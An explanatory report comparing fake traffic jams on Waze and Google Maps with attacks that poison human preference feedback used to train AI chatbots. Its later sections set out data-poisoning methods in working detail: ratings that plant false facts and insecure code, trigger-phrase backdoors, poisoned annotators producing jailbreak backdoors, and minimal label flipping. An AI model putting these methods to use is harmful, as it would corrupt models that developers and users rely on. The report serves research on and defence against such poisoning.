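# Fake probes in crowdsourced traffic maps as a precedent for poisoned human feedback in AI training

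## How do crowd reports become a traffic map or train an AI?

Crowdsourced traffic maps such as Google Maps and Waze estimate how fast cars are moving on a road from the phones of people driving along it. Companies that build AI chatbots similarly collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train the model to produce more of the answers people like. In both cases, a company combines reports from many strangers into one product that everybody uses. It cannot vouch for most of those strangers, so some reports may be false. People have made traffic maps show jams that did not exist, and in experiments, a small amount of false feedback has changed an AI model's behaviour.

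The traffic case is older. Researchers have been attacking traffic maps and proposing defences for more than ten years. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on how the two systems work.

### From a phone's position to a changed route

Road authorities used to measure traffic with sensors and cameras at fixed points. INRIX, a company that sells traffic data, describes that approach as expensive and limited to a few roads. Moving vehicles can measure traffic instead. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines a probe vehicle as one with sensors or communication devices that collect data on traffic conditions and speeds as it moves through the road network. A phone running a map app can also serve as a probe, so this report uses "probe" for both. Google announced its use of drivers' phones in *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009). INRIX now collects data from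 275 million vehicles, along with smartphones, cameras and road sensors, in over 40 countries.

Each probe sends a stream of short records, typically containing a location, time, speed and heading. GPS positions can be several metres off, so a record may fall between a motorway and the service road beside it. The software has to work out which road the phone was on, a step called map matching. *DiffMM* (2026), which proposes a newer technique, lists the hidden Markov model of Newson and Krumm (2009) among the most widely used conventional methods. This method treats the roads driven as a hidden sequence and the GPS points as noisy evidence of it. For each point, it gives every nearby road a likelihood that falls with distance. It also gives each possible move from one road to the next a likelihood, which is high if a car could plausibly have made that move. The software then picks the path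 that best explains the whole trail. A stray point beside the service road has little effect if the points before and after it lie along the motorway and no ramp connects the two roads. Widely spaced points are harder to match because a car could have taken several routes between them.

INRIX also matches whole trips rather than isolated points, partly to avoid counting train passengers as drivers on a road beside the track. It filters out pedestrians and cyclists.

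A traffic map divides roads into segments. INRIX's segments run from 10 metres to 1.6 kilometres. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's system for predicting travel times, in which segments averaged 50 to 100 metres. Once the software has assigned records to a segment, it combines their speeds into a single estimate. INRIX does this every minute, while the Google system used two-minute windows.

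How the companies combine the speeds is mostly secret. The National Academies' *Vehicle Probe Data Primer* (2025), a guide for transport agencies, calls the vendors' processing "a black box". In *Ghost Riders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested Waze from outside by sending groups of simulated cars down empty roads at different speeds. They concluded that Waze gave the larger group's speed more weight than a plain average would.

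When a segment has too few probes for a live estimate, INRIX uses the segment's historical average or, if that is unavailable, a fixed reference speed. It includes a score to indicate which type of estimate customers are getting. Live estimates also come with a confidence value from 0 to 100, based on how much data INRIX has at that moment and how well the data agree with recent and long-term observations. Google's predictions similarly rely more on historical data for roads with few live signals, according to its developer documentation.

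Traffic services judge a speed against what is usual for the road, because 25 miles an hour is normal on a residential street but a serious jam on a motorway. They therefore record each road's uncongested speed, often called the free-flow speed, and its typical speeds by time and day. INRIX stores historical averages in 15-minute steps for each day of the week, and Google's 2021 system averaged speeds over the previous 17 weeks. In a sample record from *Flow Segment Data*, the documentation of another traffic data company, TomTom, the current speed is 41 and the free-flow speed is 70, so a stretch that should take 90 seconds takes 153.

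The comparison decides a road's colour on the map. Google (2011) explained that its colours showed current speed relative to the speed limit. Its help page, *Use layers to find places, traffic, terrain, biking & transit*, now gives green for no delays, orange for medium traffic and red for delays. For Waze, Wang and colleagues found that a road turned red below 40 mph where the limit was 65, below 20 mph where it was 45, and below 15 mph where it was 25. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) inferred instead that Waze compares a road's current speed with earlier speeds on that road, because slow driving on a campus where everybody drives slowly did not register as congestion. Both teams studied Waze from the outside, and their findings can both be right, since the usual speed on a road tends to follow its limit.

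The last step is to estimate how long a route will take. That depends on how fast traffic will be moving on each road when the car gets there, which may be half an hour later, so the services combine live speeds with past speeds to make a forecast. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) gives the example of the 280 freeway in Northern California, where traffic typically moves at 65 mph between 6 and 7 in the morning and at 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon. The system that Derrow-Pinion and colleagues built joins about 20 segments into a longer stretch and uses a neural network to predict the travel time across it now and 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. To estimate a whole trip, the software goes through the stretches in order and uses each one's forecast for the time the car should reach it.

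The app offers another route if the forecast for the current one gets bad enough. Wang and colleagues found that Waze rerouted a driver only when the detour had become faster than the congested road, so a red line on the map does not trigger a new route by itself. Anyone who wants to divert traffic with false reports therefore has to make the app estimate that the current route will take longer than the detour.

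### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This makes it fluent but does not make it answer questions in the way people want. Developers address this afterwards, partly through preference tuning, which trains the model to produce answers that people prefer. The training uses preference labels, each of which is one person's recorded judgement of the model's output, either a choice between two answers or a thumbs up or down.

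Many labels come from people using a chatbot. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, studied ChatGPT's feedback buttons in May 2023. Users could give an answer a thumbs up or down and add a comment. They could also ask for a second answer and mark it as better than the first, worse or the same. Claude and Google's Bard, later Gemini, had similar buttons. OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, together with other labelled comparisons, to train GPT-4 to make things up less often than its predecessor. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe providers as collecting feedback from ordinary users and periodically retraining on it in batches.

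Developers also pay annotators, who typically see a prompt and two answers from the model and pick the better one according to written criteria. This gives the developer more control over who the raters are and what they judge, but it costs money. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites another blog's estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 model.

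In 2023 LMSYS, a research group, opened a cheaper source of human feedback called Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Within three months the site had about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses, and LMSYS published 33,000 of the conversations with their votes. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. LMArena (2025) released another 140,000 conversations, collected between April and July of that year. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, all the votes behind the public ranking have been open to the public since July 2025, and AI companies can ask for early access to data. The site's operators say in *How It Works* that companies also test unreleased models there, so votes influence how new models develop. A vote can therefore affect a model's public ranking and also become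 training data for developers who have had no contact with the voter.

### Turning choices into scores

A pile of votes does not yet say how good anything is. Each one records only that somebody preferred A to B. The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a single number and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two numbers. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, set out the version that Arena uses for its rankings. If A has score a and B has score b, then

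P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance that A wins is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. If it is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%.

In practice, a computer works backwards from the votes, searching for the set of scores that makes them most probable. If there were only two models and A won 73 of 100 votes, A's score would be about 1 higher than B's. With many models, the computer fits all the scores together. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared them.

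Arena scores whole models this way. A reward model scores single answers, and developers usually train it with the same formula. It is a neural network, often an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. At first the numbers are meaningless. For each pair of answers that a person has judged, training raises the preferred answer's number relative to the other's, so that the formula gives a higher probability to the person's choice. After many thousands of pairs, the network can also score answers that no person has rated.

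The developer then uses the reward model in place of the raters. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the language model from becoming too different from its original version.

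Two newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. In the formulas that Hillel and colleagues give, both use r, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The value of r starts at zero and becomes positive if training makes the answer more likely, or negative if it makes the answer less likely.

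Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs. It puts r where the Bradley-Terry formula has a score, so that the chance of the preferred answer winning is

1 / (1 + e^−β(r_preferred − r_rejected))

where β is a constant that the developer sets. At the start both values of r are zero and the formula gives 50%. Training raises that figure by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

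Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers, each rated thumbs up or down, instead of pairs. It compares each answer's r with a baseline that reflects how far the model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. A thumbs up pushes r above the baseline, and a thumbs down pushes it below. This suits chat products, where most people rate the one answer they see.

### Who might send misleading reports

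Combining many reports protects against a few bad ones only as long as one person cannot easily send many. The best-known way for one person to send many is the Sybil attack, named after a 2002 paper by the computer scientist John Douceur, *The Sybil Attack*. Ben Sinai and colleagues describe the attacker as creating a large number of pseudonymous identities and using them to gain disproportionate influence. Each fake identity is called a Sybil. On a traffic map, Sybils can be pieces of software that look like phones to the company's server, each reporting an invented position and speed. On a voting site, they would be extra accounts or internet connections controlled by one person. The 19,000 addresses that LMSYS counted in 2023 were connections, and one person can use several.

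Other attackers need no fake identities. Somebody could carry a bag of phones slowly down an empty street. The phones and their positions would be real, but the conclusion that cars were stuck there would be wrong. Hillel and colleagues consider an attacker with one ordinary chatbot account. This user can choose prompts and rate the model's answers but cannot write them, and gives a thumbs up whenever the model produces the falsehood the user wants it to learn. A group of real raters who agreed to mislead a developer would not need fake identities either.

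People can also mislead with honest reports by choosing what to report on. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting. Suppose a model is unusually good at Amharic and its rivals can barely read the language. A supporter of that model can write every prompt in Amharic and vote for the better answer each time. The votes are all sincere, but together they raise the model's overall ranking. Similarly, a driver could turn on a map app only when the street outside is at its slowest. Every reported speed would be correct, but the street's historical average could fall.

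An attacker can mix these methods, but they need different defences. Even perfect detection of fake accounts would not stop the bag of phones, and a test of whether each vote was sincere would accept all the Amharic votes.

The main parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Role | Traffic map | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A single report | A probe's position and speed | A preference label |
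| What the report is about | A road segment | A prompt |
| Who sends it | A driver account | A rater account |
| What the reports produce | The map | The trained model |

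## How have fake traffic jams been made?

The first demonstration was a student project. According to *Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, 2026), in March 2014 students made Waze show a fake traffic jam on the roads of the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel, and suggest routes around it. Ben Sinai and colleagues described the attack in a paper later that year.

### Fifteen emulated drivers on a campus

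The students ran the ordinary Waze app on emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer. A second app fed each emulated phone invented GPS positions, so that it seemed to be travelling along a road. The set-up used free software and one 16-core machine. Because the students used the real app, Waze could not have stopped them by making the app's communications with its servers harder to imitate. Accounts were also easy to create, since Waze asked new users for an email address but did not check that it existed.

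Waze told users that reaching higher levels would give their reports more influence, so the students first had their bots drive around the campus at average speeds for several hours.

Ben Sinai and colleagues then had to guess how Waze detected jams, because the company had never published its method. They first guessed that it looked for many stationary cars. They placed 5, 10, 15 or more stationary bots on the road, but nothing happened, even when they spread the bots out to look like a queue. They think Waze treated the bots as people who had opened the app in a parked car and not yet set off, as often happens.

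Next, the bots drove along the road more and more slowly, with short stops, but Waze still showed no jam. The attack worked only when the students added a period of fast driving at the beginning. With 15 bots following this pattern, Waze marked the road in red and gave its average speed as 8 km/h. It also switched its recommended route from one that was 1.5 km long and took three minutes to one that was 1.6 km long and took four.

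Ben Sinai and colleagues inferred that Waze compares a road's current speed with its past speeds. If they were right, the fast start mattered because it falsified the road's usual speed, and the students faked both the usual and the current speed with less than half an hour of invented driving.

The same result could also have occurred if Waze was detecting individual vehicles that slowed down, whatever the road's history. Later experiments by Wang and colleagues make this less likely, because their virtual cars caused jams just by driving slowly on roads where people normally drive fast.

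The students had also started the bots at irregular intervals and varied their movements to make them seem human. When the students switched these precautions off, the jam still appeared, so they concluded that Waze was making no visible effort to tell people from software.

Waze users can also press a button to report a jam. A false report put a notice on the map but did not turn the road red or change the routes Waze gave drivers. Ben Sinai and colleagues point out that drivers who see several warnings along a road may still decide to avoid it. To turn the road red or change Waze's routes, the students had to falsify the phones' movements.

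The students chose the campus because many people there used Waze and because it was fairly closed off, so few outsiders would run into the false jam. The paper does not give the number of real drivers on the road during the attack, so it is hard to tell how much real traffic the 15 bots had to overcome.

### One slow car on an empty road

Wang and colleagues measured how little an attacker needs to fake a traffic jam. They reported their results in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) and expanded them in *Ghost Riders*, the 2018 journal version. They chose three quiet roads in Texas with speed limits of 65, 45 and 25 mph and usually ran their tests between 3 and 5 in the morning.

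A single virtual car was enough to create a jam on each road. It only had to drive below the speed at which Waze turned that type of road red. One car was also enough on all 18 other roads the researchers tested, in five more US states and British Columbia.

One slow car can create a false jam on an empty road because no other phone is reporting a higher speed. When Wang and colleagues added faster virtual cars to stand in for honest drivers, they could still create a jam by using more slow cars than fast ones. In one test, three slow cars kept a road red on the map for 50 minutes while two fast cars drove past every ten minutes. Waze also responded to a false jam by automatically rerouting a test user mid-trip.

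Emulators take a lot of computing power, and one laptop could run only about ten. Wang and colleagues therefore worked out what messages the Waze app exchanged with Waze's servers and wrote small programs that sent the same messages without a phone, real or emulated. A single server could run 1,000 of these virtual cars using 2% of its processor capacity and 11% of its memory. A script could also register 1,000 Waze accounts in a day.

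The researchers then put all 1,000 fake cars on a secluded Texas highway in the middle of the night. Waze showed congestion five minutes after the test began and kept showing it for the full hour. It did not block the cars, although they all connected from one internet address. One car would have been enough to fake a jam on an empty road, but using 1,000 showed that an attacker could run enough cars to outnumber the honest drivers on a much busier road.

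Google had bought Waze in 2013 and was using some of its data in Google Maps, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the false events they had created on Waze appeared there too. False accidents, roadworks and objects on the road appeared on Google Maps about two minutes after they appeared on Waze, but false jams did not. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* states that Google Maps displayed the false reports without verification. A plausible reason the jams didn't appear is that Google Maps calculated congestion from its own users' phones but copied the accident reports from Waze. If so, Google's own probes protected it from the false jams, but relying on Waze's users exposed it to the other false reports. A developer who trains on a public collection of preference labels is similarly exposed to any false labels that somebody else has let in.

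To avoid affecting real people, the researchers kept scanning the area around each test for other Waze users, and they stopped two tests because somebody came near. This precaution also limits the results, because the virtual cars never had to compete with real rush-hour traffic. The researchers supplied the "honest" drivers in the tests too. Waze has also changed since the first experiments. The researchers reported their findings to the company, and by the time of the 2018 paper Waze required new users to confirm a phone number by text message.

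### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

The best-known false jam used real phones rather than emulators. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), an interview with the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, traces the idea to a May Day demonstration about three years earlier. Weckert was on a street full of marchers, with no cars nearby, when he saw that Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam there. The marchers had accidentally caused this by walking slowly with phones in their pockets. Weckert wondered whether phones alone could produce the same effect.

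Weckert needed more than a year to get 99 phones for a single day. He borrowed some from friends, along with their Google accounts and SIM cards, and rented others. Each phone had its own account and mobile connection. Weckert and a small group put the phones in navigation mode, loaded them into a handcart and pulled it through Berlin, including past Google's office. Streets on Google Maps turned from green to red, which took about an hour according to Tavori and colleagues.

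The method was unreliable. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* summarises an interview that Weckert gave to the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine*. The map did not show a jam if the cart stopped, and the group often had to go up and down the same street before one appeared. The street went back to normal if a vehicle using Google Maps drove past.

The need to keep moving matches what the Technion students found on Waze. The effect of the passing vehicle is more surprising, because under the averaging rule that Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze, 99 slow phones would easily have outweighed one fast one. Google's software may have given special weight to the fast vehicle because nobody can drive at normal speed through a real jam. Or it may have counted 99 phones in almost the same spot as fewer than 99 vehicles. We can't tell from Weckert's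 account which explanation, if either, is right.

The phones in the cart reported their real positions and movements, unlike the virtual cars on Waze, which were spoofed probes (probes that report a false position or movement). Google's software was wrong only in treating the phones as if they were in cars. A defence that checked whether each phone was really in that street would have accepted all 99. Tavori and colleagues discuss the handcart under Sybil attacks, but that label fits only loosely, since at least some of the accounts belonged to real people who had lent them.

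The evidence for the handcart is weaker than for the Waze experiments because it comes mainly from Weckert's own video and interviews. 9to5Google initially warned that the video might be fake. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) then quoted Torrey Hoffman, a Google Maps software engineer, who believed the stunt was possible. Android Authority's later interview adds that other people had repeated it, in one case with only 20 phones. Google did not dispute the stunt. A spokesperson told 9to5Google that the company treats many devices running Maps in one place as a sign of a jam, and that this was a rare case of someone exploiting that.

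Google's public reply was good-humoured: "Whether via car or cart or camel, we love seeing creative uses" of its maps. It added that it could already distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India, Indonesia and Egypt, but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Working out what is carrying each phone is one approach to the problem, and INRIX does something similar when it filters pedestrians and cyclists out of its data.

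It is less clear whether Google later did anything about handcarts. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's page for the *24th Art Division Social Impact Award*, which Weckert's work won, Google told the artist it was improving its ability to tell vehicles apart, including handcarts. As of the February 2020 interview, however, Google had not contacted Weckert directly. The festival may be describing a later message or loosely paraphrasing the public statement.

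### Emulated crowds and a simulated city

Two years later, Cihan Eryonucu and Panos Papadimitratos of KTH, a university in Stockholm, published *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps* (2022), which targeted more than congestion. Their 2024 paper, *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification*, cites it as an example of placing many emulated devices in an area to make a place look more popular than it is. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) also counts it among the successful attacks on commercial navigation services. An attacker could therefore use emulated phones on Google Maps, as on Waze, without Weckert's cart and without being in the same city.

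None of these attacks showed how much a false jam harms other drivers, because measuring that on a real service would mean misdirecting real drivers. Söderhäll and colleagues instead used an existing simulation of Ingolstadt, a German city, with 187,500 vehicles over 24 hours, and built a simple navigation service for it. Half the vehicles used the service and reported their position and speed every second. For each road, the service averaged the speeds from the last five minutes. It then directed each user along the route with the shortest estimated travel time.

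The first experiments tried to divert a single driver. On three roads with no honest users, one Sybil was enough. Adding more made no difference, and only the reported speed mattered. On three other roads, which had honest users, the attacker needed at least 4, 6 and 12 Sybils. Sybils also had to report a slower speed when the driver's next-best route was much worse, because the target road had to look slower than that route.

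Söderhäll and colleagues then attacked larger groups of drivers. They looked for roads with high betweenness centrality, meaning that many of the shortest routes between places in the network pass through them. They excluded some of these roads, such as motorways that were the only way into the city, because drivers there had no other route to take. This left six targets of one or more roads each. The researchers attacked each target at three times of day, with attacks of 20, 40 and 60 minutes at each time, for a total of 54 attacks.

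On average, the Sybils made up only about 3% of the service's users across the city, but 76% of its users on the roads under attack. The service estimates traffic separately for each road, so the attacker could concentrate the Sybils on a few roads and outnumber the honest drivers there. Similarly, a group that supplies 3% of a developer's preference labels could supply most of the labels on an unusual topic.

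Drivers who avoided the target roads took 20% longer on average over the part of each journey where the attack changed their route, so the effect on a whole trip would usually be smaller. The attacks had no clear effect on drivers who used the target roads anyway. Results varied from place to place, and for one target in the morning rush hour, the diverted drivers lost less time to traffic than they would have without the attack.

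An attack can become easier once it starts to work. Honest drivers on a road report its true speed, which raises the service's speed estimate. When the service sends them elsewhere, those reports stop, and the attacker needs fewer Sybils to keep the false jam going. The diverted drivers can also cause real congestion on other roads. During one 60-minute attack, the road that lost the most traffic had 302 fewer honest users than normal, and the road that gained the most had 110 more.

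The 20% figure comes from a simulated service that was probably easier to fool than Google Maps. It had no historical speeds to fall back on and didn't try to detect Sybils. Söderhäll and colleagues also chose roads where they expected an attack to do damage, so a false jam on a typical street would probably matter less.

### Has anyone done this for real?

The demonstrations are good evidence that people can fake traffic jams, but the evidence that anyone has done so for profit or to cause harm is much weaker. Tavori and colleagues review the real-world demonstrations up to 2026 and describe only the Technion attack, the experiments by Wang and colleagues, and Weckert's handcart, all of which were research or art.

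Residents who want less traffic outside their homes have an obvious motive to fake jams. *PRADA* (2024), a study of attacks on route recommendations, cites a 2016 news story from the security company Sophos headlined "Waze to go: Residents fight off crowdsourced traffic for a while". A news story is much weaker evidence than the experiments, in which the researchers controlled the false reports and could watch the map change. In the Technion tests, pressing the button to report a jam did not change Waze's routes, so a resident who did only that would have had to rely on drivers reading the warning and choosing another road.

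Interfering with GPS could also create a fake jam. A suitable radio transmitter can imitate satellite signals and make nearby phones calculate the wrong position, which their owners would then report without knowing it. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) warned that cheap programmable radios had made this kind of "road traffic poisoning" possible. Tavori and colleagues also explain how false positions could spread from phones to a traffic map. Neither warning is a documented case of a jam made this way, and none of the demonstrations that Tavori and colleagues describe used radio interference.

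There is better evidence of people faking their location in other apps. Wang and colleagues mention "ghost drivers" on Uber, who invented rides to earn bonuses, and Pokémon Go players who sent false GPS positions to cheat. In both cases, the person faking the data got a direct reward. Someone who fakes a traffic jam usually gains only a quieter street or a faster drive, which may be one reason cases are hard to find.

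Another possible reason is that a successful fake is hard to recognise afterwards. Drivers who take the detour never see that the road was empty, and once the false reports stop, the map looks the same as it would after a real jam had cleared. Only the companies that run the maps can search their records for suspicious patterns. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that malicious fakes are rare.

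## How can false feedback change an AI model?

A spoofed probe can report any position and speed, but an ordinary chatbot user can only prompt the model and rate its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, first published in July 2025 and since revised, Hillel and colleagues at MIT tested whether ratings alone can teach a model something false.

### Rating an undecided model

Suppose an attacker wants a model to describe an invented animal, the "wag", as real. If the attacker asks what a wag is, the model will usually answer that there is no such animal, so there is no false answer to reward. The attacker instead writes a prompt telling the model to choose at random between a false statement about wags and a true one, and gives the false statement a thumbs up whenever the model chooses it.

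According to Hillel and colleagues, an effective prompt for this attack resembles the question that other people will later ask, so that training on one affects the answer to the other. The model must give the false answer often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time, because training would then have nothing left to change.

A simplified calculation shows why an even split works best. Let p be the chance that the model gives the false answer. Training on one thumbs up for that answer shifts the model's choice by an amount proportional to 1 − p, since an answer that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. The attacker can give the thumbs up only when the false answer appears, which happens a fraction p of the time, so the average effect per prompt is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so an evenly split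 model shifts about 25 times as far per prompt.

Models follow such instructions often enough for the attack to work. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time. The study's two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr (7 billion parameters each), did so 47% and 68% of the time, respectively. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check the prompts and did not try to retrain it.

The main experiments trained Zephyr, a model that anyone can download, using KTO, the method that learns from single thumbs up and down. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers created the attacker's ratings themselves to imitate the records of a real chatbot.

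The researchers then asked the model to choose between a statement that treated wags as real and one that did not. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a wag?" An attacker who could write false answers directly into the training data raised the figure to 97%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only its general ability would probably have missed the attack.

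The same method worked on more realistic targets, including false financial news such as a claim that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day. The attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false headlines from 34% to 81%. The starting rate was high because small models often guess wrongly about such questions.

The attacker also tried to make the model write insecure code by rewarding programs that connected to a financial website without checking its security certificate, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the connection. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended solutions. The open-ended result matters more in practice because programmers ask for code instead of choosing between two versions, and they could easily miss one unsafe setting in a program that otherwise works.

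### Where the attack was weak

The model was much less likely to repeat invented facts in open-ended answers. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering any options, the model went back to its original answer, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. It also didn't repeat the false news when asked open-ended questions. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. One ordinary user is unlikely to supply 5,000 ratings, let alone half of a company's feedback.

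A multiple-choice question is easier for the attacker because it already contains the false statement, and the model only has to pick it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack also worked in open-ended answers because the model could already write both versions, so training only had to change which one it was more likely to write. To describe a wag, the model had to replace its existing answer with a new one.

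However, preference tuning can teach a model an invented fact. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, with the same 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. The weak point seems to be the contrived prompt, which tells the model to choose at random. A model can learn to prefer the false statement under that prompt without learning to give it in reply to a plain question.

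The attack was also much weaker with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. They don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but the effect is much smaller either way.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment that poisoned 10% of the answer pairs used for DPO to make the model express a negative view of AI unprompted. The model learned to rate the poisoned answers above the alternatives, but this only partly carried over to what it wrote in response to new prompts. The paper suggests that this is because DPO compares the two answers in a pair, so training can succeed by making the rejected answer less likely while the preferred answer remains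 too unlikely for the model to write.

DPO is still vulnerable to attackers with more control. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested models that take images and text, and its attack had a high success rate with only 2% of the pairs poisoned. The attacker prepared a large pool of false pairs and selected those likely to have the most effect, whereas an ordinary user can only rate the answers the model gives.

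Hillel and colleagues did not test any company's training process, which may filter feedback or give it little weight, but they did contact the major providers about the attack. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a published account of a commercial chat system, describes a more cautious use of thumbs up. The system's developers trained a model to predict them but decided not to use the predictions as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, for example, when the chatbot was saying thank you and good night, so training on these ratings would have encouraged flattery.

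The developers used the predictions as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. False ratings would have to change the predictions and then outweigh the other scores before they could affect the chatbot. An attack of the same size would probably have less effect there than in the MIT experiments, where the model trained directly on the ratings.

### Why more honest feedback may not help

The MIT results suggest that a few hundred false ratings may change a model even when millions of other ratings are honest. In the false-news test, Hillel and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 and increased the ordinary feedback to 10,000 examples. The model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time, even though only about 1% of its training data was poisoned. Across their tests, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share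 of the data.

Their explanation is that the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things. A thumbs up for a good recipe has little effect on what the model writes about the S&P 500, so it does little to cancel a false rating on that subject. The attacks in the Ingolstadt simulation exploited a similar weakness.

If this is right, a developer would gain more from a few hundred honest ratings about share prices than from another 10,000 about recipes. Hillel and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and their experiments did not compare the two kinds of honest feedback. The 73% figure comes from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that 100 ratings can make a model produce false news unprompted.

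Better evidence that the number matters comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to give models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, the trigger. Their poisoned documents contained the trigger followed by gibberish, to teach the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

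The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Even so, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating example answers. Their attack's success on an 8-billion-parameter model again depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when they increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. This fits the explanation from MIT. Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to teach the model to ignore it.

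These experiments did not use preference labels. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that companies normally do. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

By contrast, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and others of attackers who add false comparisons to a preference dataset. The analysis found that the number of false comparisons had to grow in proportion to the size of the dataset.

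Both findings could be right if they apply to attacks with different goals. An attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour has to counteract all the honest labels, which is harder in a larger dataset. But even a large dataset may contain almost no honest labels about one obscure subject, so its size may do little to stop an attacker from changing the model's answers about that subject.

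If a company has 10 million ratings and an attacker needs to supply 1% of them, that would take 100,000 false ratings and a big operation. If a few hundred are enough, one determined person could supply them. The MIT experiments stopped at about 10,000 examples, so they can't show whether a few hundred false ratings would work among 10 million.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Paid annotators can corrupt feedback in different ways from chatbot users. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who writes prompts and also judges the answers. This annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the word.

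Poisoning 0.5% of the labels, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. Without poisoning, the model scored the safer answer higher about 75% of the time. When the secret word was present, the poisoned version did so only 44% of the time, so it preferred the harmful answer more than half the time.

Affecting the language model that then learned from those scores took about 5% of the labels, roughly ten times as many as affecting the scores themselves. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker no longer controls the answers or their labels during this step. The attack needed fewer labels when it covered only one harmful subject, such as murder, or when training went over the data more times.

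A fixed secret word is fairly easy to find because it rarely occurs in normal conversation. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead used an angry style of writing as the trigger, which a search for one suspicious word would not find. They built a collection of more than 5,000 angry expressions and combined a selection of them with violent requests in the poisoned data. The resulting model was more likely than those from earlier attacks to give harmful answers when violent requests came with angry wording it had not seen in training.

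Many annotators cannot write their own prompts, so they can give false feedback only by choosing the wrong answer, which flips a label. Each flip takes effort and increases the risk of being caught, so an attacker would want to flip as few labels as possible.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) found a way to carry out an existing attack with fewer flipped labels. They start with a set of flips that is known to work and look for a smaller set with the same effect.

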